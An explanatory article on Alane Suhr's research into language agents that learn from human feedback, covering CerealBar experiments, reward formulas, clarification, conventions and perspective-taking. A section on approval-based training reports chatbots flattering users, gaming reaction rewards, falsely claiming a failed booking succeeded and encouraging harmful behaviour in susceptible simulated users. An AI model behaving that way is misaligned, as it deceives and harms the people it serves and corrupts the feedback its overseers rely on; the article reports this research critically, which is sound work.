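# Alane Suhr's research on language agents that learn from human interaction

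## What does Alane Suhr want language agents to do?

Alane Suhr is an assistant professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. Suhr works in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and studies the language people use while doing something together in a shared place. Much of the work involves building software agents that take part in these exchanges and improve by interacting with people.

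According to Suhr's personal homepage, Suhr earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and engineering, with a minor in linguistics, from Ohio State University in 2016, and a doctorate from Cornell under Yoav Artzi in 2022. Suhr then spent about a year in Seattle on Yejin Choi's team at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, before moving to Berkeley.

Suhr has mostly stated the aims of this research briefly, in talk abstracts and biographies, lecture slides, the homepage and technical papers, nearly all of which are joint work. There are recordings of several talks, including the dissertation defence, but there seems to be no long interview. People write abstracts to attract an audience, and a speaker's biography can go unedited for years, so a change of wording in one of them is weak evidence of a change of mind. In these statements of aims, Suhr doesn't explain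 why the emphasis moved over the years or take a position on catastrophic risk from AI.

### A person, a robot and two mugs

In *Interactive Language Agents*, a talk at Sonoma State University, Suhr (2025) defined agents as "systems that map observations and instructions to executable actions". For example, a person in a kitchen with two mugs might tell a household robot, "Put the mug by the window on the shelf." The robot has to choose a movement based on that sentence and a camera image.

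The rule that does the mapping is called the agent's policy. In the systems Suhr works on, the policy is a neural network that assigns a probability π(a | o, x) to each action a the robot could take next, given an observation o and an instruction x. The network may be a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. That text can name a movement or be a sentence for the person, such as "This one?"

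Suppose the robot picks up a mug and the person says "thanks". The designers might record that as a reward of +1, and "no, the other one" as a reward of −1. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network to maximize the expected total reward, by making actions with high rewards more probable in similar situations. Nobody has to demonstrate the right movement to the robot, but a person or program still has to supply the rewards, and much of Suhr's research concerns where they could come from.

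The exchange in the kitchen is also grounded, or situated, which means its words refer to a world that both parties can perceive and act in. A network can learn what mugs and windows are from a large body of text, but the robot has to look at the kitchen to tell which mug the person means, or whether "by the window" describes a mug or a spot on the shelf. If the robot stands across the table from the person, it may also need to reverse "left". After a week of these exchanges, the person may just say "the chipped one", which the robot would understand but which would puzzle a visitor.

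### The aims from 2020 to 2026

As a doctoral student, Suhr was already building systems that "understand natural language in situated, collaborative interactions" by designing tasks, model architectures and learning algorithms, according to Facebook Research's fellowship profile *Alane Suhr* (2020). In this description, people are partners whose words the system must interpret, and there is no mention of the system learning from them.

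Two years later, Suhr's argument centred on learning from users. In the abstract for a job talk in Chicago in spring 2022, *Reasoning and Learning in Interactive Natural Language Systems*, Suhr (2022) wrote that people who are not experts could use robots and databases if they could talk to them. But the meaning of a sentence depends on what the two parties have already said and on their surroundings, and each turn affects what comes next, both within a conversation and in later ones. Suhr concluded that learning from static data, meaning a fixed set of examples that people have labelled in advance, is "both challenging and ineffective" in this setting.

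In the abstract, Suhr proposes addressing this difficulty by having systems learn from their users' reactions. These can be explicit, as when a user tells the robot it did well, or implicit, as when the user gives up and moves the mug. A system that learned from both could keep improving after its release without anyone paying for more labels. This is what Suhr means by continual learning, and the main testing ground for it became CerealBar, a game in which one player writes instructions for another to carry out. In the abstract for the Stanford version of the talk that February, Suhr also promised work on learning to recover from errors.

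The argument shows that interaction produces plenty of reactions, but only experiments can show whether those reactions are informative enough to train on. A person who moves the mug, for example, may be correcting the robot or may just want a drink.

Suhr's biographies have described this aim in similar terms since April 2024. According to the one for a Stanford seminar that month, Suhr's research focuses on systems that use language and "communicate with and learn from human users". The same wording accompanied the Sonoma talk in March 2025 and a talk for the online Agentic AI Frontier Seminar that September. The biography for a July 2025 workshop talk, *Training Language-Conditioned Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, is worded differently but has much the same content, including algorithms that let systems "acquire language through interaction".

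Suhr's talks also widened in scope. According to the abstract of MIT CSAIL's *Training Language-Based Agents*, which Suhr also used for the September seminar, pre-training on large amounts of web text does not adequately teach agents to follow instructions in embodied environments. Suhr proposed exploration, in which the agent tries things and learns from the outcome, with human users in some projects and simulators in others. The tasks included navigation, device control and software engineering. At Sonoma, Suhr described automatic evaluations that can improve an agent without demonstrations or human annotation. A program then supplies the reward, instead of the human user described in Suhr's biography. Learning from users and learning from automatic evaluations both avoid the need for large sets of labelled examples, which was the complaint of 2022.

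Suhr's homepage, as of June 2026, presents things in a different order. It first describes the research as "the study of language and language use" through a computational lens, especially in situated and multi-agent interactions. Suhr is most excited about "explicating computational analogies to" the use and structure of language, or even finding the computational processes that underlie them. Technology comes last, with the statement that the work "often intersects" in practice with efforts to design and deploy it. The description does not include learning from users, which is the core of every biography since 2022.

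On Suhr's homepage in 2022, the study of interaction was a way to build better systems, but by 2026 the systems look more like instruments for studying language. Learning from interaction remained a large part of what Suhr taught that spring. The interest in language for its own sake was not new, and Suhr seems to have pursued both lines of work for some time. In 2024 Suhr gave a talk at the Simons Institute, a Berkeley centre for the theory of computing, which the newsletter #AcademicRunPlaylist (2024) recommended for taking on questions such as what words mean and what language is. The programme of another Simons workshop, IVADO's *LLMs, Cognitive Science, Linguistics, and Neuroscience* (2025), lists a talk by Suhr titled "Do LLMs Use Language?" In March 2025 Suhr gave the talk on agents to engineers at Sonoma, and five days later spoke at the cognition colloquium of Berkeley's psychology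 department.

### Two senses of "language agent"

The two lines of work correspond to two ideas of what a language agent is, which Suhr posed as questions in the abstract for the April 2024 Stanford seminar. A language agent could be a system that acts in an environment by drawing on the information latent in text, as encoded by a large language model, or it could be an agent "whose action space necessarily includes the use of language" with other language users.

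A program that is told once to book a train ticket and then clicks through a website to do it is an agent in the first sense. It uses what it learned from its training text about timetables and "confirm" buttons, and it doesn't need to say anything to anyone. The kitchen robot is an agent in the second sense if it can ask "Which mug?" A system can also fit the second sense without fitting the first, such as a small network trained only to describe coloured shapes to a partner, with no web text.

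In the abstract, Suhr announced work from both perspectives and described humans as the original "(and perhaps only?)" natural language agents. The aside in brackets relates to the title, "Do LLMs Use Language?", because it leaves open whether systems that produce fluent text use language as people do. The 2025 Sonoma definition, with its observations, instructions and actions, is closer to the first sense. Suhr's most developed framework addresses the second sense, in which the other party is part of the problem the agent has to solve.

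### What makes an interaction

That framework comes from *Language use in embodied interaction*, a lecture Suhr gave in spring 2026 for Berkeley's natural language processing course. Suhr began by dividing interactions according to whether the environment's dynamics depend on the agent's policy. They don't in a single-agent interaction, for which Suhr's example is navigation, but they do in a multi-agent interaction, as when human users adapt to an agent over many turns or meetings.

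The definition is more exact than the labels. Taken literally, it separates partners who adapt to the agent from partners who do not, so a human who answered every move by an unchanging rule would count as part of the environment. A building responds to a robot, since a door opens when pushed, but the way it responds is fixed. If P(o′ | o, a) is the probability of observing o′ after observing o and doing a, that probability is the same whichever policy chose the action. With a person, the probability changes because the person adapts to the robot's behavior. If the robot keeps misreading "by the window", for example, the person might stop saying it and start to point, or give orders in three-word pieces.

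Suhr names the "second order dynamics arising from mutual adaptation" as the main challenge. The robot's designers retrain it on a week of recorded commands, but those commands came from a person who was adapting to the robot as it was before retraining. By the time the robot is retrained, the person has changed, and they change again in response to the new robot. This strengthens the 2022 objection to static data, because the agent's own presence makes the data outdated. It also makes progress hard to measure. If more mugs reach the shelf in the second week, the robot may have improved, or the person may have learned how to talk to robots.

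Suhr describes three things an agent could learn. The first is skill at the task, or "learning to act", such as how to grip a mug by the handle. The second is the structure of a language, including its syntax and the meanings that words keep across contexts, such as what "under" means in any kitchen. The third is the use of language within an interaction, where two people settle on a name for something, such as "the chipped one" for a mug, and keep using it. Psychologists also call this kind of convention a conceptual pact. A robot could learn the first two in other people's kitchens, but it can learn a new pact only by taking part in one, and that pact may be useless with the next person.

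The framework grew out of joint work, and on its first slide Suhr thanks collaborators from a December 2024 workshop at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. The workshop's report, *Human in the Loop Learning through Grounded Interaction in Games*, by Bernardi, Hockenmaier and colleagues, includes a summary by seven participants, including Suhr, on what agents can learn through interaction. The seven found that existing methods concentrate on single turns, and that very few deal with the intricacies of longer exchanges. The methods lacked ways for an agent to quantify its uncertainty about a partner or to ask for clarification. Some relied on records of human preferences from conversations that the learner took no part in, and the seven argued that models trained this way struggle to reflect what people want, particularly over many turns.

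Suhr divides the design of interactions that agents can learn from into four parts: incentives, environment, participants and communication channel.

Incentives range from fully collaborative to fully competitive, with negotiation games in between. Suhr also includes under incentives how long the interaction lasts, how hard and risky the task is, whether participants' pay depends on the result, and whether they are having fun. The environment may be flat or three-dimensional, open or guided. Its designer decides what participants can assume is common knowledge and whether they will encounter objects they have no name for.

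Participants can have roles, such as leader and follower, or none. They can also differ in what they know, perceive or can do. Suhr distinguishes temporary differences, such as when one participant can't see behind a wall, from lasting ones, such as expertise. Participants may communicate by voice, text or simple signals, with or without delay, noise and enforced turn-taking.

These choices determine what the participants need to say. In Suhr's account, participants use language to build shared understanding, by bridging asymmetries and resolving uncertainty, and to coordinate action, by planning and negotiating. If a person and a robot had identical views of a kitchen with one mug in it, they would have few reasons to talk, and the robot could learn little from the conversation. In the abstract of a December 2024 workshop talk, *The Cooperative Testing Initiative*, Suhr called real conversation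 "messy and flexible" and said its dynamics depend partly on how the interaction is designed. The talk, joint work with Alexander Koller, introduced a collection of recorded conversations between players of the puzzle game Portal 2, which gives them many unfamiliar objects to discuss.

### "Alignment" in the lecture

The word "alignment" occurs three times in the slides, in two meanings. Under language use within an interaction, Suhr lists "(non-AI) 'alignment' between participants", the linguists' term for how conversation partners converge in the way they speak. She uses the same meaning in labeling an example from the Portal 2 recordings "Alignment via conceptual pacts". In it, one player says "let me point it", and the other later proposes "you be the pointer", turning the verb into the name of a job.

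The remaining use comes under incentives, where Suhr notes that knowing one's own incentives and those of others is "related to the AI 'alignment' problem", the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Suhr does not explain the relation in the slides, but probably means that a robot has to work out what the person wants from incomplete evidence, while the person has to guess what the robot's training rewarded.

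Suhr's "non-AI" separates the two meanings, and in practice a robot can satisfy either one without the other. It could learn all of the person's pet names for the crockery and still pursue a reward that has little to do with a tidy kitchen. Another robot could have exactly the same goal as the person but fetch the wrong mug because nobody had told it which one was chipped.

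## How can an agent learn from the people who use it?

The fullest test of Suhr's idea that agents should learn from their users' reactions took place in CerealBar, a game that Suhr, Artzi and colleagues introduced in 2019. Two players move through a 3D landscape of houses, trees and ponds and work together to collect cards, earning a point for every set of three cards that all differ in colour, shape and number. The leader can see the whole map, decides which cards to take next, and types instructions for the follower, who can see only what is ahead.

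In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi (2023) had a person play the leader and an agent play the follower, which could step forward or backward, turn left or right, or stop. They added approve and disapprove buttons, which the leader could press at any moment while the agent was moving. The leader could also press a reboot button to cut short an instruction that was going badly wrong, and this counted as disapproval too.

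### From button presses to rewards

Nothing in the game ties a press to a particular action, and people press late. Suhr and Artzi dealt with this by subtracting a fixed reaction time of 0.2 seconds from every press. If action i starts at time tᵢ, and the leader makes press j at time sⱼ, with fⱼ = +1 for approval and −1 for disapproval, then the reward for the action is

rᵢ = sign of the sum of all fⱼ for which tᵢ < sⱼ − 0.2 ≤ tᵢ₊₁

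An action has no reward of its own if nobody pressed anything in its window or if the presses cancel out. It is then given the reward of the next action that has one, if there is one within the next eight actions.

In an invented example, the agent starts actions at 0, 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4 seconds, and the leader approves at 0.9, disapproves at 2.0 and approves again at 2.9.

| Action | Start | Press, after subtracting 0.2 s | Own reward | Reward used in training |
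|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn right | 0.0 s | Approval at 0.7 s | +1 | +1 |
| Step forward | 0.8 s | None | None | −1 (inherited) |
| Turn left | 1.6 s | Disapproval at 1.8 s | −1 | −1 |
| Turn back to the right | 2.4 s | Approval at 2.7 s | +1 | +1 |

The correction keeps the approval at 0.9 seconds from going to the step forward, which had only just begun. The step forward then has no press of its own, so it gets the same −1 as the left turn. This makes sense if the leader needed a moment to see that the agent was heading the wrong way. But if only the left turn was a mistake, the agent is penalized for a correct step.

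In the real games, about 63.1% of actions received direct feedback, and inheritance raised the share with a reward to 82.2%. Suhr and Artzi checked 100 instructions by hand and found that about 7% of the rewards were wrong, and that inheritance had not increased that rate. They also used some filters specific to the game. For example, when a user disapproved of a stop action, earlier actions did not inherit the disapproval, and they discarded approval for an action that left the players with an invalid set of cards.

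### The update

The agent then learns from these rewards as a contextual bandit, which means that it judges each action by its immediate reward and ignores what the action leads to later. A method that estimated long-run consequences could in principle learn more, but it would usually need more data, and each game cost about $2.91. For an action a, taken after observation o and instruction x, the network's parameters θ move in the direction

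c · r · ∇ log π(a | o, x; θ)

The update makes the action more probable when r = +1 and less probable when r = −1. The gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π, so it can grow without limit as the probability of a disapproved action approaches zero. The weight c prevents this. It is the action's probability under the network being trained, divided by its probability under the agent that took it, and capped at 1. Suppose an agent turned left with probability 0.5, the user disapproved, and the network being trained now gives that turn a probability of 0.05. The weight is 0.1, so the old mistake has little further effect. For an approved action whose probability has risen from 0.5 to 0.9, the ratio is 1.8, but the cap keeps the weight at 1 so that the network doesn't overfit to things it already does well.

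Before the first round, Suhr and Artzi trained the agent on 8,790 instructions from games between two people, treating every human action as a +1. After each round they retrained it from scratch on those demonstrations and all the feedback so far.

### Did the agent improve, or did the players?

The main study ran for 11 rounds, with 3,368 games and 46,573 instructions, and cost about $15,944. Crowdworkers watched replays of 800 instructions from each round and judged whether the agent had carried them out. Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 82.1%, counting every reboot as a failure. The average score rose from 3.3 points to 5.3. After 59.8% of games, up from 27.7%, the leader agreed that the follower had completed all its tasks.

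The players changed their instructions too. The share of instructions asking for several cards at once fell from 6.5% at the start to 3.7% at the end, and players mentioned landmarks such as trees and ponds less often. These easier requests alone would have raised the agent's accuracy. To measure the effect, Suhr and Artzi ran the original agent again alongside the final one, assigning games at random without telling players which agent they had. The original agent now scored 70.4% and the final one 83.6%. They estimate that user adaptation accounts for roughly a fifth of the improvement.

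This is a much better control than most studies of deployed systems have, though it can't fully remove the effects of players and agents adapting to each other. The players had spent many rounds with agents more like the final one than the original, and they may have learned to phrase things to suit it. That could inflate the 13.2-point gap, but probably not by much, since the original agent also did better with these players than it had at the start.

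Another experiment compared five versions of the agent over five rounds, with 200 games per version in each round. The version that discarded disapproval learned more slowly, reaching 76.8% by round four, compared with 81.0% for the standard version. Leaders still had the disapprove button and didn't know it had no effect, so this result is little evidence of how an interface with only approval would work. Inheritance mattered less than it had seemed to in early trials. The version without it was about two points behind in round three and soon caught up.

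Another version started from about a quarter of the demonstrations and improved from 34.8% to 64.2%. A weak agent can learn this way, but people have to play the early games with it, and they rated only 2% of its first-round games positively.

Suhr and Artzi compared feedback with demonstrations for only three rounds, because they ran out of recorded human games. Over those rounds, an agent trained on feedback did about as well as one trained on additional demonstrations from the same number of games. Feedback was cheaper because nobody had to play the follower.

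Accuracy began to level off after round six. Suhr and Artzi suspect the cause was their network, which was small and trained without any pre-trained language model. The users are a more serious limitation. The 108 qualified workers earned a bonus for every point, so they made more money when the agent followed instructions better, and they had to give feedback on more than 75% of instructions to enter the better-paid expert group. The experiment shows that an agent can learn from frequent, noisy but mostly honest feedback, but not that ordinary users would supply it.

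### Learning from what people do

One way around that problem is to need fewer button presses. In an earlier experiment, described in *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior* (Kojima, Suhr and Artzi, 2021), the agent was the leader and a person was the follower. A planning program chose a path for the follower, and a neural network put that path into words. The agent learned mainly from whether the follower took that path. Afterwards the follower also answered two yes-or-no questions, whether they had managed to follow the whole instruction and whether it was well written.

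Suppose the agent's plan is for the person to fetch the red card, but the person fetches the blue one and reports that everything in the instruction was correct. The instruction failed to convey the plan, but it seems to describe fetching the blue card well, so the researchers paired it with the path the person took and used the pair as a positive example. If the path had matched the plan, the instruction would also have been a positive example for the plan. If the person answered "no" to either question, the instruction became a negative example for the plan.

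Over 14 rounds, the share of instructions that people carried out as planned rose from 44.7% to 79.3%. The original network scored 45.1% when it was redeployed in the final round, so users adapting to the system explains almost none of the gain here. A version that learned only from where people walked, ignoring the two questions, completed about as many tasks, although people said its instructions were correct less often. The negative examples needed a weight like the one in the later study. Without it, training produced a largely unusable system.

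However, the agent's vocabulary shrank, and it began to leave out landmarks that the follower needed. Of 100 failed instructions from the first round, 8 were too vague, compared with 26 of 100 from the last round. Failures were much rarer by then, so these vague failures rose from about 5.5% to 7% of all instructions. Kojima and colleagues suggest that followers may make up for a missing detail by looking around until they find the card. If so, an agent that sees only the final path would get the same reward for a vague instruction as for a clear one.

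People also react to chatbots without pressing anything. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers as they read chatbot answers, and used webcams to estimate where they were looking. With these data, a model's accuracy at predicting which answers people preferred rose from 55% to 64%, a useful gain, though the model was still wrong more than a third of the time.

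### Which part of the answer was wrong?

In CerealBar, people give feedback within a second or so of the action it concerns, but feedback on a long written answer usually comes later. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model gets a single number at the end of each answer. A low number doesn't show whether the second sentence was false or the last one irrelevant.

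Suhr was one of nine authors of a proposal for more specific rewards. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked annotators to mark errors where they occurred. From these marks they trained three reward models. One checks each part of a sentence for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, another checks each sentence for false or unverifiable claims, and the last scores the whole answer for missing information. The reward after word t (strictly, after a token, which may be part of a word) is

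rₜ = Σₖ wₖ Rₖ(segment ending at t) − β log(P_now / P_start)

Rₖ is the score from reward model k, which applies only where one of its segments ends, and wₖ is a weight the designers choose. The last term penalizes drifting too far from the original language model, which helps keep the text fluent.

They tested this on questions whose answers had to draw on supplied passages, with 3,853 training examples. Marking errors took an annotator about six minutes per question, the same as ranking answers by preference, whereas writing an example answer took about 15. In a human evaluation on 200 test questions, fine-grained training produced fewer relevance and factual errors than training on overall preferences. On overall quality, the judges preferred the fine-grained model's answers in 30.5% of cases and the preference-trained model's in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. This lead is modest but notable,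 because the preference-trained model had trained on exactly that kind of overall judgement. It may be partly because overall judgements are hard to predict. The preference model picked the answer that people preferred only 57.2% of the time, while the completeness model was right in 70.9% of its comparisons.

The other task was to make the language model GPT-2 less toxic, which involved only one kind of error. Wu and colleagues used an automatic toxicity detector to supply the reward, and compared scoring every sentence with scoring the whole text once. Scoring every sentence worked better, even though both rewards came from the same detector. It reduced average worst-case toxicity from 0.192 to 0.081, while a single score reduced it to 0.130.

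The three rewards for question answering conflicted. More weight on relevance produced shorter answers that were less complete and contained more factual errors. When the researchers removed the relevance reward, answers grew by about three quarters, mostly because the model copied the passages. Separate rewards let people see and adjust this trade-off, but someone still has to choose the weights. Wu and colleagues also noted that they had carefully controlled the quality of their feedback, and that feedback from the public would not always be as good.

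### Approval as a reward in deployed assistants

Other researchers have since used feedback from the public. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users can leave on a message. About 0.1% of messages get one, whereas 63.1% of actions in CerealBar received feedback. The researchers trained a model to predict the reactions and combined its score with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, much as Wu and colleagues had combined their rewards.

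In a live randomized test, a weight of 0.1 on the predicted reactions raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. Han and colleagues' reward-model scores for helpfulness and safety both fell, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight, though they describe both as maintained. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a proper one. They often give one when saying goodbye, and when the chatbot was trained too strongly to earn hearts, it learned to sign off with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

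OpenAI ran into a related problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it in advance liked it.

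That account shows a weakness in how the model was checked before release. User approval was part of both the reward and the test, and such a test is poorly suited to detecting a model that has become too good at winning approval. The account doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data.

Judging only from the set-up, I expect approval to be a worse signal in a chat than in CerealBar. A CerealBar leader watches the follower walk and loses points if it takes the wrong card, while a chat user often can't see the mistake.

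Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) built such a case in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. A simulated user asks a chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the failure. Users tended to react badly when told of an error, and after training on their reactions, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

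In simulated therapy conversations, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who would reward it for doing so. It learned this even when only 2% of users were susceptible, and it behaved properly with the rest, so the problem would barely show in an average over all users. The users were language models following prompts, so the experiment shows that such training can produce this behaviour, but not how often it would with real users.

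In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied real users' ratings of Anthropic's assistant Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by scripting a personal message word for word. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. But ratings were well below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their own values, often with expressions of regret. Timing seems to matter a great deal, because someone who sends a scripted message may not find out it was a mistake until days after rating the conversation, whereas a CerealBar leader learns within seconds whether a turn was wrong.

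Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting answers by its scores had little effect on how often they were disempowering, which suggests that training on human preferences doesn't have to make the problem worse. But models already flatter users a good deal, and such training could amplify this. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did.

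Suhr and Artzi warned that systems that learn continually need guardrails and monitoring, because they may learn behaviour that harms users. Their results support learning from users' approval when users can see what the agent does and share its goal. The evidence from chatbots suggests that approval becomes much less trustworthy as those conditions weaken.

### Feedback in words

Suhr and Artzi proposed natural-language feedback as the next step, and eventually full dialogue. A user who says "No, the card behind the pond" tells the agent what to do instead, which a disapprove button can't do. They suggested starting with buttons, to give the agent some basic competence, and gradually moving to words.

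Chatbot users already give this kind of feedback without being asked. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that it makes up more than half of users' messages in the later turns of long conversations. Praise was risky to train on because some of it came from people congratulating a model for breaking its safety rules. The researchers therefore had a stronger model use the complaints to rewrite the original answers, then trained smaller models on the results.

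One small model, Vicuna-7B, was trained on answers from WildChat conversations that a stronger model had rewritten after seeing users' complaints. It scored 6.86 on a benchmark of short questions, compared with 6.38 when the stronger model rewrote the answers without seeing the complaints. On longer and harder questions, the same method lowered the score from about 28.0 to 23.4. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unspoken wishes, which may hurt when the instructions are already clear.

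The graders may be partly at fault. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise answers from real conversations, both with and without the user's complaint. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, and a small model in 53% and 26%. For the cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, they asked another language model which revision was better. It chose the corrected one 34% of the time for the large model's revisions and 54% for the small model's.

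If that holds up, benchmarks graded by language models have understated the value of what users say. But the figures for real conversations are uncertain. A language model also judged whether each problem had been fixed. It did so by checking whether the revision addressed the complaint, which favours revisions written with the complaint in view. Its agreement with human annotators was weak on real conversations (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but good on artificial errors (0.81). Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested revisions of single answers. They did not retrain a model on the complaints and return it to its users, as Suhr and Artzi did 10 times with feedback from their buttons.

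## How can an agent learn what people mean and make itself understood?

An agent can use a correction such as "No, the card behind the pond" only if it can work out which card is meant and from whose viewpoint it is behind the pond. People work out such things constantly, often without noticing. To study how they do it, Tomlin, Zhou and colleagues, including Suhr, recorded 18 pairs of strangers playing Portal 2 for *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* (2025). Each player can open two linked doorways, called portals, on the walls of a 3D world, and most of the puzzles need portals from both players. The players sat in separate rooms and talked by voice, and nobody told them who should lead. The resulting Portal Dialogue Corpus contains 11.5 hours of play and about 24,500 utterances, which average 4.4 words.

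In one exchange, a player called Blue faces a wall and asks the other, Orange, to put a portal "up here", expecting Orange to see where Blue is looking. Orange asks, "Where?" To clear up the confusion, Blue says the portal should go on "this wall", so that it points at the circle, and Orange agrees. Blue also jumps up and down in front of the wall.

Another pair of players invents a term for a manoeuvre. Blue proposes to jump while Orange places a bridge made of light, which "sort of catches me". In a later level, Orange reuses the verb, saying, "You might be able to catch it."

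Left and right can also be confusing. When Orange tells Blue to go right while the two face each other, they have to establish whose right Orange means. They settle on Blue's, but when Orange next says "left", Blue overcorrects and moves to Orange's left.

GPT-4o labelled 532 of the utterances as requests for clarification and 1,922 as corrections. These counts are rough because GPT-4o agreed with human annotators less than the annotators agreed with each other.

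### Three habits and how well models manage them

In the 2026 lecture, Suhr said that people ask for clarification because they are uncertain about or surprised by what someone has just said. They do so more often when precision matters, when the line is noisy, or when the two people know or see different things. Repeating an instruction back can serve the same purpose as a question. An agent can learn the missing fact from the answer, such as which wall to use, and perhaps something more lasting, such as what this person usually means by "here". Suhr noted that language models don't ask for clarification as people do, perhaps because they learn from single turns of static data.

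More recent models still tend to guess. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, gave models ambiguous requests, such as one about "senior" employees, where "senior" could refer to age, rank or length of service. A simulated user answered the models' questions based on a fixed list of preferences. Without special instructions, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 usually answered immediately, and made about 0.8 to 1.2 wrong assumptions per conversation.

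It is much easier to make a model ask questions than to make it ask useful ones without repeating itself. On general-knowledge questions, telling GPT-5.4 to ask when a request was ambiguous cut its wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation. But repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83 per conversation, and conversations became more than twice as long. With a prompt refined on records of earlier mistakes, 39.5% of conversations had no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions, compared with 31.8% without instructions and 24.6% with the plain instruction to ask.

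Models may often detect ambiguity and answer anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, often recognized 60–80% of ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but asked for clarification in at most about 5% of their answers. The models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so they may not have recognized ambiguity as well as the title suggests.

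Suhr said people form conventions to avoid repeating themselves and to refer efficiently to new things, especially in long interactions. An agent that helped form a convention could learn the new term, what is worth naming, and what its partner tends to notice. Citing 2024 work by Hua and Artzi, Suhr said models can follow a person's conventions but need heavy prompting to propose new ones and stick to them.

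Researchers test this with reference games, in which a speaker describes a target and a listener tries to pick it out. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), pairs played 50 rounds with ten tangrams, which are abstract figures made of simple shapes. Pairs of people shortened their descriptions from 20 words to 6, while the listeners' accuracy rose from 81% to 93%. Pairs of GPT-5 models reached 99% accuracy, but their descriptions shortened only from 58 words to 56. When a person played with GPT-5, accuracy reached only about 70%.

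People mostly described the figures by analogy, such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 tended to describe their geometry. Telling GPT-5 to use short analogies brought its descriptions down to human length, but pairs of a person and GPT-5 were still less successful than pairs of people. This result is worse than Suhr's summary suggests, because a model that could simply follow its partner's labels should have closed more of the gap.

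Two copies of GPT-5 seem to agree on labels because they are the same model, and they may not be forming conventions at all. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) took speakers from different pairs who were describing the same figure and compared their wording as if they had been partners. People's labels overlapped less in these artificial pairs than in real ones, because the speakers had no shared history, but GPT-5's overlapped about as much. Jones and colleagues' GPT-5 pairs did improve from 56% in the first ten rounds, so they learned something from playing, but two copies may learn the same thing separately.

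Suhr's third case is perspective-taking, which lets people understand each other with less effort when they see a scene from different places. An agent could learn whose left a speaker means, how willing its partner is to adapt, and what its partner can see. Suhr said language models are "generally, not great" at this and tend to describe things from their own viewpoint. The training data may contribute to this, since tasks with photographs usually take the photographer's perspective.

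That weakness persists in versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, which *LeRF* (Xiao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested on spatial questions about still images. The models answered 80–84% of questions correctly from the camera's viewpoint, but 43–56% from the viewpoint of someone or something else in the picture, or of an imagined observer. Because the questions involve no partner, they test whether a model can work out another viewpoint, but not whether it would do so unprompted in conversation.

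### What a wrong pick reveals

Suhr had already tried to teach a model this skill through its mistakes. In *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication* (2024), Tang, Mao and Suhr placed two viewers in 3D scans of real rooms, with three balls that both could see. The speaker saw the target ball as blue, but the listener saw all three as red, so the speaker had to describe the target's location. The listener couldn't ask questions.

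Pairs of people succeeded in 87.6% of scenes, where guessing would give about 33%. Describing scenes to human listeners, GPT-4o succeeded in 64.9% and LLaVA-1.5, a weaker model with public weights, in 55.7%. The best model listener chose the right ball for 69.2% of human descriptions. All these models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models perform. In figures from Suhr's lecture, people used the listener's viewpoint, as in "on your left", in about a quarter of their descriptions, and LLaVA-1.5 did so in about 3%.

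A reference game omits much of what a helpful agent has to figure out. Both players know that the listener should pick a ball, and only one answer is correct, so none of the reference games here test whether an agent knows what a user wants overall.

To train LLaVA-1.5, Tang and colleagues had it describe a target in each of 200 scenes and showed each description to three people. As with the CerealBar agent that gave instructions, even when a description fails, the listener's choice shows what the words conveyed. If the model describes the ball by the door as "the ball on the right", and a listener facing the other way picks the ball by the window, then the description fits the ball by the window better.

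A correct pick earned a reward of +1. After a wrong pick, the reward was

r = p(x | o, chosen ball) − p(x | o, intended ball)

Here p is the probability that the speaker model would produce description x for that ball, given its view o. To increase this reward, the model must become more likely to produce x for the ball the listener chose and less likely to produce it for the ball it was supposed to describe. One wrong pick may be a slip or a guess, but collecting three picks for each description reduces the noise.

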